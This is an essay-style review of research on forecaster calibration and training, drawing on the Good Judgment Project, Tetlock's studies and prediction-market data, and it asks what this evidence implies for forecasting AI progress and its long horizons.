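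In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren reported that expert bridge players were also very well calibrated. In bridge, two partners bid for a contract, which commits them to winning at least a certain number of rounds. After the bidding, the players estimated how likely the contract was to succeed.

However, playing regularly isn't enough to make players well calibrated. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the study at four amateur tournaments in Warsaw and collected 2,318 predictions from 190 players. Contracts that the players considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time, while those considered certain or almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time. At two of the tournaments, three randomly chosen players received up to 200 złoty (about €46) depending on how accurate their predictions were, but this made no difference.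 Larger or more certain rewards might have helped, but the players may not have known how to do better.

Bridge players often think about whether a contract will succeed, but Krawczyk and Wilamowski point out that they rarely make explicit forecasts. They can therefore play for years without learning how often their "90%" contracts succeed. The reviews that Perceptronics describes found that knowing a subject does not guarantee good calibration, and that people seem to need training or procedures aimed at their judgement as well.

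None of this shows that weather forecasters or expert bridge players would be well calibrated about anything else. They may have learned to monitor their own knowledge, which would help them on other subjects, or they may have learned which cloud patterns or hands of cards go with a 30% chance, which would not. Their records fit both explanations equally well. AI researchers are usually more like the Warsaw amateurs. They know their subject and often think about where it is heading, but few state and score probabilities every day.

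### Hubbard's case for trivia training

Douglas Hubbard, whose company sells the course that the Canadian analysts took, argues in *How to Measure Anything* that practice on trivia makes people better at forecasting real events. His best-known evidence is a 1997 experiment with Giga Information Group, which advised companies on information technology. Analysts at the firm took his training and then made predictions about the industry. A group of the firm's clients made predictions without the training. The analysts turned out to be well calibrated and the clients overconfident.

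This is the right kind of test because it compares trained and untrained people on real forecasts about a subject that nobody had practised. But Hubbard did not assign people to the two groups at random. The analysts studied the industry for a living and the clients did not, so the analysts might have been better calibrated even without training. Critics also object that he has not published the underlying data.

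Their second objection is that the other studies people cite for this kind of training stay within one subject. The oil company Shell, for instance, had young geologists practise on wells whose results were already known, and their forecasts for new wells became better calibrated. This shows that people can learn calibration in a field by practising in it, but not that they could have learned it from trivia questions.

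The critics are right that this evidence does not establish Hubbard's claim, but there is some evidence of transfer. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found some across different kinds of trivia question, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a little from generic questions to football. It is therefore reasonable to expect trivia practice to somewhat reduce overconfidence about events in the near future, at least when people give probabilities rather than ranges. These results do not justify treating someone who does well on a trivia test as calibrated on every subject.

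Shell's approach also suggests that people who want to forecast AI could instead practise on AI questions whose answers are already known. This is easy for benchmark scores, because there are many past results that a trainee may not have seen. There are no past cases of AGI arriving or of a catastrophe to practise on, so any training for those questions has to come from another subject.

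## What forecasting tournaments add to the evidence on training

From 2011 to 2015, the US government paid for a series of tournaments in which thousands of people forecast world events. One of the competing teams gave a randomly chosen share of its forecasters up to an hour of training. This is the largest test so far of whether brief, general instruction improves forecasts of real events. But the forecasting training covered base rates, updating and averaging as well as overconfidence, so the results can't show what calibration practice alone would have done.

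### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency that serves US intelligence, sponsored the tournament. Five university-based teams competed to give the agency the most accurate daily probabilities. The Good Judgment Project won so clearly in the first two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

Each of the four tournaments lasted about nine months and had 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), IARPA required each question to have a clear answer, generally within a year, and left out events that it thought were less than 10% or more than 90% likely. In the first three years, questions stayed open for 114 days on average.

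The forecasters were volunteers, and nearly all had a university degree. They received up to $250 a year for taking part, regardless of accuracy. They chose which questions to answer and could change a forecast at any time. The project scored each person's current forecast every day and averaged the daily scores. It used the version of the Brier score in which a constant 50% forecast scores 0.50. Leaderboards showed people their scores as questions closed.

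The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams of about 15. Most who returned the next year stayed in the same group.

### What CHAMPS KNOW taught

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the training changed. In the first year there were two alternative courses, one teaching probabilistic reasoning and the other teaching people to imagine different scenarios and question their assumptions. By the third year there was a single course with ten items, whose initials spell CHAMPS KNOW. In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick the items they had used. The last column of the table gives the average score of the forecasts linked to each item, adjusted for question difficulty.

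| Item | What trainees learned to do | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Ask how often similar events have happened | 0.17 |
| Hunt for information | Look for the right evidence | 0.38 |
| Adjust and update | Revise a forecast as far as new evidence justifies | 0.44 |
| Mathematical models | Use statistical models where they exist | 0.26 |
| Post-mortems | Review a forecast once the outcome is known | 1.04 |
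| Select questions | Answer those where they have an advantage (later, decide how much effort each deserves) | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | Consider what the main political figures want | 0.36 |
| Norms | Consider the influence of institutions and their rules | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | Seek out different political views | 0.63 |
| Wildcards | Allow for accidents and surprises | 0.40 |

Untrained forecasters' explained forecasts averaged 0.49. Comparison classes were the only item with a statistically reliable link to better accuracy. Chang and colleagues illustrate comparison classes with the US intelligence judgement, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. At the time, about 13% of the world's countries and about 17% of those in the Middle East had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A forecaster who starts from 17% needs strong evidence to become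 nearly certain.

Post-mortems and other perspectives were reliably associated with worse accuracy. When Chang and colleagues excluded forecasts linked to those two items, the five remaining items on probabilistic reasoning, taken together, were reliably associated with better accuracy, but the three remaining political items were not. These are only correlations, because forecasters chose when to use each item. For instance, people usually write post-mortems after a forecast has gone badly, which may explain their association with worse accuracy.

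The course also explained calibration and resolution and warned about overconfidence. Moore and colleagues mention a short quiz in which trainees stated their confidence in each answer and then saw how accurate they had been. So the course included a little calibration training, though much less than Hubbard's 200 questions.

### How much accuracy improved

In the first year, people who took the probability course averaged 0.38 and untrained people 0.42, an improvement of 10%. The improvement was 12% in the second year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth, though Chang and colleagues summarize the range as 6% to 11%. All four were statistically significant.

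These figures exclude anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. In the first year, 152 untrained people answered more than 30, compared with 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. The training may have put off some less committed people, leaving the trained groups keener than the controls. However, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, included nearly everyone assigned in the first two years and also found that training helped.

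The control group took no alternative course, so trained people may have done better partly because they felt better prepared and tried harder. In the fourth year, trained people reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting, and untrained people 4.1. But trained people updated their forecasts more often, making 4.3 forecasts per question in the third year, compared with 1.9 in the control group. Chang and colleagues found that the extra updating explained part of the benefit of training in two of the four years. Mellers and colleagues found that, in the first two years, training still helped after they accounted for how often people updated.

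A course can improve forecasts without making people better calibrated. The scenario course improved scores by 11%, about as much as the probability course did among people working alone, but Moore and colleagues found that it had no effect on overconfidence.

Practice and cognitive ability also predicted accuracy, largely independently of training. Chang and colleagues measured ability with tests of numeracy, abstract reasoning and the habit of checking an intuitive answer. After the first year, there was no sign that training helped able people more or less than others. Tests of perseverance and open-mindedness added little to the predictions of accuracy. Together, training and these factors explained only 10% to 20% of the differences in accuracy between people.

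The result for practice is harder to interpret because Chang and colleagues measured practice by the number of forecasts a person made on each question. People who updated often had fresher information, and since the project scored every day's forecast, updating would have improved their scores even if they learned nothing from it. Having taken part in an earlier year made no significant difference.

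### Overconfidence over three years

Moore and colleagues analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts that 2,860 people made in the first three years. They compared the probability people gave to the answer they thought most likely with how often those answers were right.

Untrained people working alone were 64.9% confident on average and right 60.7% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 4 points. Trained people working alone were 63.5% confident and right 61.5% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2 points. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from better accuracy. In teams, overconfidence was 2.8 points without training and 0.7 with it, but that difference could be due to chance.

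The benefit of training lasted the full nine months, much longer than most laboratory studies follow people. Regular scores may have helped preserve it. But people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first, so feedback and experience were not enough to improve calibration further.

Even the untrained forecasters were unusually well calibrated. Reviews of earlier research had found average overconfidence of about 9 points, so the training had less to correct here than it might have elsewhere. The training also did not fix extreme overconfidence. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, but the 7.8% of forecasts made with certainty came true only 84% of the time. Trained and untrained forecasters showed the same drop in accuracy near 100% confidence.

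### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, investigated how the training worked by splitting forecasting error into three parts. They explain the idea with a fair coin that someone tosses twice, while forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. The base rate is 25%, and a forecaster who says 25% every time has an average squared error of 0.19. Three changes show what the parts mean:

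- **Information.** A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. The error falls to about 0.13.
- **Bias.** A forecaster who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% every time. The error rises to 0.20.
- **Noise.** A forecaster learns the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. They also say 0% or 50%, and their forecasts still average 25%, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. The error rises to 0.25.

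In the full model, each event depends on the sum of all the signals for and against it, Z*, and happens if that sum is above zero. A forecaster's reading of the signals is Z. The three parts are then:

Bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]

Information = Cov(Z, Z*)

Noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

Bias is how far the forecaster's readings are too high or too low on average. Information is how closely the readings track the truth, and noise is the variation in them that is unrelated to the truth.

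Satopää and colleagues applied the model to yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, using the forecasts that stood 30 days before the outcome. They arranged every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so bias meant systematically expecting too much or too little change. To measure what bias, information and noise each contributed, they replaced one group's values with the other group's, one at a time, and averaged the results over every possible order.

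| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Each figure is the model's estimate of how much that part reduced the Brier score. Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to reduce bias. The model's estimates imply that untrained people working alone gave change an average probability of about 38%, and trained people about 37%, although change happened only about 19% of the time. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training helped people turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently, and that starting from base rates made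 their forecasts steadier.

This matters for transfer because reducing noise should improve forecasts on more subjects than knowledge of a single subject would. Someone who learns to use probabilities consistently and ignore irrelevant news while forecasting Greek politics can do the same on any other subject, including an epidemic, where knowledge of Greek politics wouldn't help. This is an inference from how the training worked, since the project did not test the same people in an unrelated field.

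Overconfidence also counts as noise in the model, because random variation pushes forecasts too far towards 0% or 100%. Some of the reduction in noise may therefore be the drop in confidence that Moore and colleagues measured, which would make forecasts worse in a field where people were already underconfident.

Reducing noise would not help much where many people share the same mistaken expectation. Averaging their forecasts would not help either, since Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Because training also works largely by reducing noise, an hour of it might noticeably improve one AI researcher's forecasts while adding little to the average forecast of several hundred.

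### Training and selection

The superforecasters were selected for their accuracy, so their achievements can't simply be credited to the training. At the end of each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in elite teams. The first 60 came in equal numbers from 12 experimental groups, four of which had received no training, so a third of the original superforecasters had earned their places without it.

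Mellers and colleagues compared the groups' Brier scores in the second year, on questions that were open for at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

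In the middle weeks, superforecasters scored 0.20 better than untrained people working alone. Training people who worked alone improved their score by only 0.03.

Natural talent does not explain all of the remaining gap. The superforecasters' results did not fall back towards the average in their second year, as they should have if their first-year success had been only luck. That points to skill, but they had also joined teams of other excellent forecasters, which may have improved their results enough to hide some decline. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) concludes that superforecasters were partly discovered and partly created. Since nobody assigned people to elite teams at random, the tournaments can't show how much of their performance came from each.

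A superforecaster's track record is a reason to pay attention to their estimate about AI, if that record is relevant to AI. But the record isn't evidence that an hour of training would make AI researchers forecast equally well.

### How far the evidence reaches

The tournaments provide better evidence of transfer than the laboratory studies. The researchers assigned training at random, repeated the comparison for four years, and measured its effect months later on forecasts of real events. The questions covered bond yields, the Syrian civil war, Arctic sea ice and Ebola, and the training taught none of these subjects. Forecasters' accuracy also carried over from one set of questions to the next. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that forecasters' skill was surprisingly consistent over two years.

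But most of the questions were about politics and economics, the fields for which the project had designed the course. Forecasters gave probabilities for a list of possible answers, so the results provide little evidence about forecasting ranges of dates. They also provide little evidence about very small probabilities, since IARPA avoided events it considered very unlikely. Nearly every question closed within months, and forecasters saw their scores. Forecasts of next year's AI benchmark results share most of these features, while forecasts of AGI or catastrophe share few. It is therefore reasonable to expect training to help modestly with the benchmark forecasts.

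Base rates may also be harder to find for AI. Chang and colleagues point out that comparison classes were the most useful item in the course, even though sceptics had said base rates would be hard to find for political events they considered unique, such as Greece leaving the euro. That is a reason to try comparison classes on unfamiliar events, but political forecasters could at least look up how earlier crises had ended.

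The status quo also usually held. On the questions that Satopää and colleagues analysed, someone who gave every change a 19% chance would have scored about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score. That is better than trained people working alone (0.19) and untrained people (0.21), but worse than superforecasters (0.08). Nobody could have known the 19% figure in advance, but the comparison shows how well general scepticism about change would have worked. The same habit does badly where change is common. If half of the possible changes happened, saying 19% every time would score 0.35, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. Superforecasters who expected too little progress in AI may have applied this habit in a field where it no longer worked.

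## Long horizons and questions with little feedback

Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Forecasts about AI often look ahead by years or decades. A longer horizon could lower resolution, because the future is harder to know, and could also worsen calibration if people don't lower their confidence to match. Calibration training could help only with the second problem.

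### Experts' forecasts over five years

In the late 20th century the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, asked experts to forecast politics and economics in about 60 countries. Each expert gave probabilities for two countries they specialised in and two they did not. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same.

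Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compared forecasts for the next year or two with longer ones, most of which covered three to five years. Muehlhauser's review gives the scores:

| Forecasts | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 1–2 years | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Specialists, mostly 3–5 years | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Non-specialists, 1–2 years | 0.024 | 0.023 |
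| Non-specialists, mostly 3–5 years | 0.020 | 0.021 |

Calibration hardly depended on the horizon. In every row, the stated probabilities were typically about 14 to 16 percentage points away from the actual frequencies. Resolution was lower over the longer horizon, at least for the specialists, who predicted about 13% of the variation in outcomes on Tetlock's scale, compared with about 16% over the shorter one.

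On longer forecasts, the specialists' resolution was still well above zero, which is what a forecaster who knows nothing would score. This counts against the claim that longer forecasts are worthless, which people sometimes support by citing Tetlock's 2015 statement that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". The drop in accuracy was much smaller than Muehlhauser had expected, but the specialists didn't have much accuracy to lose. Even in their own fields, they had trouble beating a simple extrapolation from base rates on questions about leaders, policies and the economy.

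The Good Judgment Project also produced a little evidence about longer horizons. An unpublished report from its fourth year measured, roughly, how often forecasters gave more than 50% to the answer that turned out to be right. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly beyond a year, though that is a long extrapolation from such short questions.

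### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few questions about the next 10 and 25 years. The last of these could be scored in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons. In 1997, they also made forecasts about changes to national borders.

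The researchers chose these subjects to avoid questions as hard as naming the US president 25 years ahead or as easy as ranking Pakistan above Iceland as a nuclear risk. They looked for things that change slowly, with 5% to 25% of the possible changes happening over 25 years.

Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. So the rate of decline depends on the subject, and knowledge that improves forecasts over five years may also improve longer ones.

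In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) notes that the experts' 25-year forecasts had a Brier score of 0.07, which he considers not terrible. On the 0-to-1 version of the score, a forecaster who always gave the base rate would score between about 0.05 and 0.19, depending on how many of the changes happened, so 0.07 could reflect skill or none.

The forecasts could also be tested against only one course of history, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored them as if events had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses, including small samples, crude measures of expertise and a rushed schedule that gave forecasters little time to think. They see their work mainly as a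 reason to run better studies.

Long horizons also require a kind of arithmetic that calibration courses don't teach. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. Some people add up the yearly chances and get 100%, while others in effect average them and stay at 1%. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people usually underestimate how fast risk accumulates. In their example, a forecaster gives 50% for five years, 60% for ten and 60% for 25. If the yearly risk is constant, 50% over five years implies 75% over ten and 97% over 25.

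Two such errors can also cancel out. If the true five-year risk is much lower than 50%, this forecaster's failure to raise the later figures brings those figures closer to the truth. A good score at 25 years therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster reasoned well.

### Why old predictions teach so little

Researchers can avoid waiting decades for results by checking predictions that people made decades ago. Muehlhauser tried this and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value.

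Many old predictions are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or wide access to several ordinary ones. Even precise predictions can be hard to check if nobody kept the relevant statistics. Most old forecasts also came without probabilities, so their calibration can't be measured. And without a simple forecast to compare them with, such as a continuation of the existing trend, nobody can tell whether the successes were impressive or easy.

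Scoring was another problem in a study of more than 400 old forecasts that Muehlhauser commissioned. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, someone predicted which antennas would make up the deep-space communication stations in 1985. The prediction was right, but the researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas had already been in place in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

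People forecasting AI can avoid some of these problems by writing precise questions now and attaching probabilities to them, but they will still have to wait for the answers.

### A million market forecasts

Prediction markets have produced far more data than Tetlock's experts did. Traders on these markets buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents is usually read as a 70% probability. The preprint *The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, 2026), published in PNAS in October 2026, studied 1,014,122 resolved forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The forecasts covered ten years and 12 subject areas, with horizons from hours to years.

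Overall calibration was excellent. "Can't beat that," wrote the economist Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a news report on the study, forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate as the event approached, mostly because people got better at separating what would happen from what would not (resolution). Similarly, the forecast horizon affected the resolution of Tetlock's experts more than their calibration.

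The pattern had exceptions in important areas. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. With AI, however, the usual complaint is that forecasters expected too little progress. Someone who lowered the probability in an AI forecast to correct for the bias in technology forecasts as a whole might therefore make the forecast less accurate.

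Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues that calibration is a poor standard because a perfectly calibrated market can be as uninformative as a doctor who gives every baby a 50% chance of being a boy. But his comparison of Brier scores suggests that the markets do carry information, since they consistently beat the alternative forecasts he tried, except for sports betting odds, which come from another kind of market.

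A larger problem for anyone interested in AI is that little of the data concerns distant events. The abstract does not give the number of forecasts, out of the million, that looked years ahead, but the mix of subjects on these sites suggests that the share was small. On Kalshi, for example, about 93% of the contracts classified in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) were about sports, cryptocurrency prices, finance or the weather. Most such questions resolve within days or weeks. Good calibration a quarter of the way through a four-day contract is good calibration three days ahead, which is weak evidence about ten-year forecasts, even with a million contracts.

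The preprint went further than this evidence allows by suggesting that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract omits this and says that the forecasts gave informative estimates of how likely events were.

### How the meaning of a price changes with the horizon

Le separates the horizons, using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. He sorts the Kalshi trades by subject, size and time left, and fits this equation to each group:

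log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability implied by the price, and P is the actual probability of the event at that price. The constant a measures any general tendency to overestimate or underestimate how likely events are. The slope b shows whether prices are too extreme or too cautious. If a is zero and b is 1, prices are perfectly calibrated.

A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, so the market is underconfident. With a slope of 1.32, events priced at 70% happen about 75% of the time, and events priced at 90% happen about 95% of the time. A slope below 1 means that prices are too far from 50%, so the market is overconfident. With a slope of 0.69, events priced at 70% happen only about 64% of the time.

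Averaged over all the Kalshi groups, the slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. The averages hide large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days | 1 week–1 month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
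| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Weather prices were overconfident in the last hour and underconfident more than a month ahead. Political prices were underconfident at almost every horizon, and the same was true on Polymarket. Le estimates that a political contract priced at 70 cents one week before the outcome has about an 83% chance of paying out.

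These results are consistent with the PNAS study. When researchers pool many subjects and horizons, overconfidence in some can cancel underconfidence in others, and the most common kinds of contract have the most influence on the overall result. A market can therefore look almost perfectly calibrated overall even when its prices on a particular subject, a month or more ahead, need a large correction.

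Le estimates that about half the variation between the slopes is statistical noise, so the exact figures are uncertain. He also leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the results don't cover very small probabilities. Even the "over a month" forecasts are fairly short-range for AI forecasting. The Kalshi data run from July 2021 to December 2025, so no scored forecast could have looked more than four and a half years ahead.

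The slopes show that calibration on questions that close tomorrow can't be assumed to hold for questions that close next year, even on the same site and subject. They don't show that people become underconfident about distant events. Le describes the pattern without identifying its cause, and part of it may come from the way markets work. Someone who pays 95 cents for a contract that will certainly pay $1 in two years earns less than 3% a year, so traders have little reason to push the price higher. A survey of AI experts would not have this problem.

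### When only early answers can be scored

Many AI forecasting questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date. They can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens, but can't resolve "no" until the deadline. This distorts the track record of anyone who forecasts on them.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of happening within ten years and is perfectly calibrated, so 50 of them will. After two years, ten have happened and the other 90 questions are still open. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions finds ten forecasts of 50%, all of which came true. The forecaster appears to have badly underestimated the pace of change, but only because the 50 milestones that won't happen in time can't be scored until the ten years are up.

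*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrates the effect by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knows the exact chance of each one. The forecaster's probabilities looked too low at every point before the last deadline, and matched the outcomes only after all the deadlines had passed.

Lehmann then looked for the effect in 435,259 real Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the events (1.7%) had a deadline after that date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 events raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes by 1.47 percentage points for a given forecast.

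That distortion is small, but a set of questions about AI milestones could have a much larger share with distant deadlines. If many of the questions resolved so far did so early, forecasters would seem to have expected slower progress than they actually did. Anyone who uses such questions to argue that people underestimate AI needs to rule this out. Questions about a fixed date, such as what the best score on a benchmark will be at the end of the year, don't have this problem because they resolve at the same time whatever the answer is.

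The remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed, as Metaculus does in its public track record. This leaves out questions that have already been resolved but whose deadlines are still in the future. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a probability for each year. For example, a forecast that gives the probability of AGI arriving in 2027, in 2028 and in each later year can be partly checked every December.

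Scoring can also change what people say in the first place. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider forecasters who care more about rewards they will get soon than about rewards they will get later. If the site scores each question as soon as the event happens, an early "yes" brings an early reward, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating the chance of one. In their simplest case, the forecaster's best answer is:

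G = (E + P₁r) / (1 + P₁r)

E is the probability the forecaster believes, P₁ is the chance that the event happens early, and r is the extra value of an early reward as a fraction of a late reward's value. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, a forecaster who values an early reward twice as much as a late one (r = 1) does best by reporting 58%.

Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in forecasting tournament data that people respond to this incentive. They conclude that existing forecasts of this kind probably overstate the chance that events will happen early. So the record can make forecasters look too slow to expect change even though the incentive pushes them to predict it too soon. Training can't correct either distortion, and feedback from a biased record could teach forecasters the wrong lesson.

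### How many forecasts it takes to judge someone

Even without these distortions, a forecaster needs a long record before anyone can judge their calibration. It is hard to tell from a short series of claims made with 90% confidence whether the forecaster is right 90% of the time or only 80%.

Suppose a researcher wants no more than a 5% chance of mistaking the 80% forecaster for the 90% one, and an 80% chance of recognising the 90% forecaster correctly. The number of independent forecasts required is approximately:

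n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]²

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% in the researcher's requirements. The two square roots measure how much luck affects each forecaster's results. The result is 83 forecasts, or about 85 in practice.

A trivia trainee can answer 85 questions in an afternoon. Someone who makes one suitable forecast a month about the following month needs about seven years to make as many. If each forecast looks ten years ahead, the last result arrives about 17 years after the first forecast, and feedback on the early forecasts comes too late to improve most of the others.

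Making all 85 forecasts at once would shorten the wait to ten years, but those forecasts probably wouldn't be independent. Questions about AI over the same decade all depend on how fast the field moves. If progress is faster than a forecaster expected, they may be wrong about dozens of milestones for the same reason. When every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, n forecasts contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

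n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, 85 forecasts provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Adding more questions at the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasts can never exceed ten. To learn more, researchers need questions from different periods or different subjects, but using different subjects again raises the problem of whether calibration transfers between them.

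Using many forecasters doesn't solve this either, because a thousand people who answer the same ten questions have still been tested on only ten outcomes. Researchers can use the answers to compare the forecasters on those questions, but not to tell how well the group as a whole would do in another decade.

### Whether short-run habits help or mislead

Sempere, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, thinks that good short-term forecasters may have habits that don't suit the long term. For example, they may have learned to assume that things usually change more slowly than people expect. This assumption worked well in the Good Judgment Project, where the status quo usually held. Sempere worries that it could mislead forecasters over longer periods, especially if they feel that their intuitions work but don't know where those intuitions came from.

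The compounding formula shows how this could happen. An event with a 5% chance of happening in any six months has a 64% chance of happening within ten years. A forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 95% of the time on the six-month question, but will be wrong 64% of the time if they carry that habit over to the ten-year one. This is true even if the pace of change stays constant.

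Feedback may not expose an underestimated risk for a long time. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other catastrophe. On average it takes 50 years for one to happen, and until then people who say 0% have a better record than people who correctly say 2%. There is an 82% chance that the people who say 0% will still be ahead after ten years. Even after a catastrophe, their Brier scores give them little reason to change. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, someone who always said 2% would have a total score of 0.98 (lower is better), compared with 1.00 for someone who always said 0%.

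Sempere also suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of relative technological stagnation. If so, the experience that improved their calibration in that period would worsen it when AI is advancing quickly. Forecasters can get some practice on long horizons with apps that ask about the past while hiding later information, but Sempere considers these an imperfect substitute.

Muehlhauser argues that calibration training should still help somewhat. Most people are very overconfident, and training makes them less so. Few are underconfident to the same degree, so lowering confidence should help on average. In several studies, the benefits of training on one topic carried over to others. He concedes that he knows of no study that trained people on short-term predictions and then tested them on long-term ones, but he sees no good reason to expect long-term forecasts to be an exception.

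Sceptics answer that the studies tested transfer between subjects with plenty of relevant evidence, and that the skill may not carry over to speculative subjects. They also think anyone who argues for deferring to forecasters about AI should explain how the skill would transfer. One possible explanation is a habit of lower confidence, but that only helps people who start out overconfident.

Le's finding that long-horizon prices were underconfident does not necessarily contradict Muehlhauser's argument. A market price combines many people's views, and a combined forecast can be too cautious even when the individuals are not. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence for an event and each reasonably says 70%, the combined evidence may justify 95%, but their average is still 70%. A person could therefore benefit from becoming less confident even if the market price is already underconfident.

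Sempere and Muehlhauser could both be right, because they are concerned with different errors. The short-run habit of expecting little change moves a forecast of major change towards 0%, whereas lower confidence moves it towards 50%. If someone gives a major change only a 3% chance over 20 years, calibration training would tend to raise that figure and so work against the habit. But choosing between 6% and 40% requires a view about how quickly the subject changes, which practice on trivia can't provide.

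## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against what happened. Most forecasters underestimated progress, and superforecasters were usually further off than AI experts. Forecasters also overestimated progress in some areas, including on a well-known software test and in clean-energy technology. The record is still limited, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

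### Early contests

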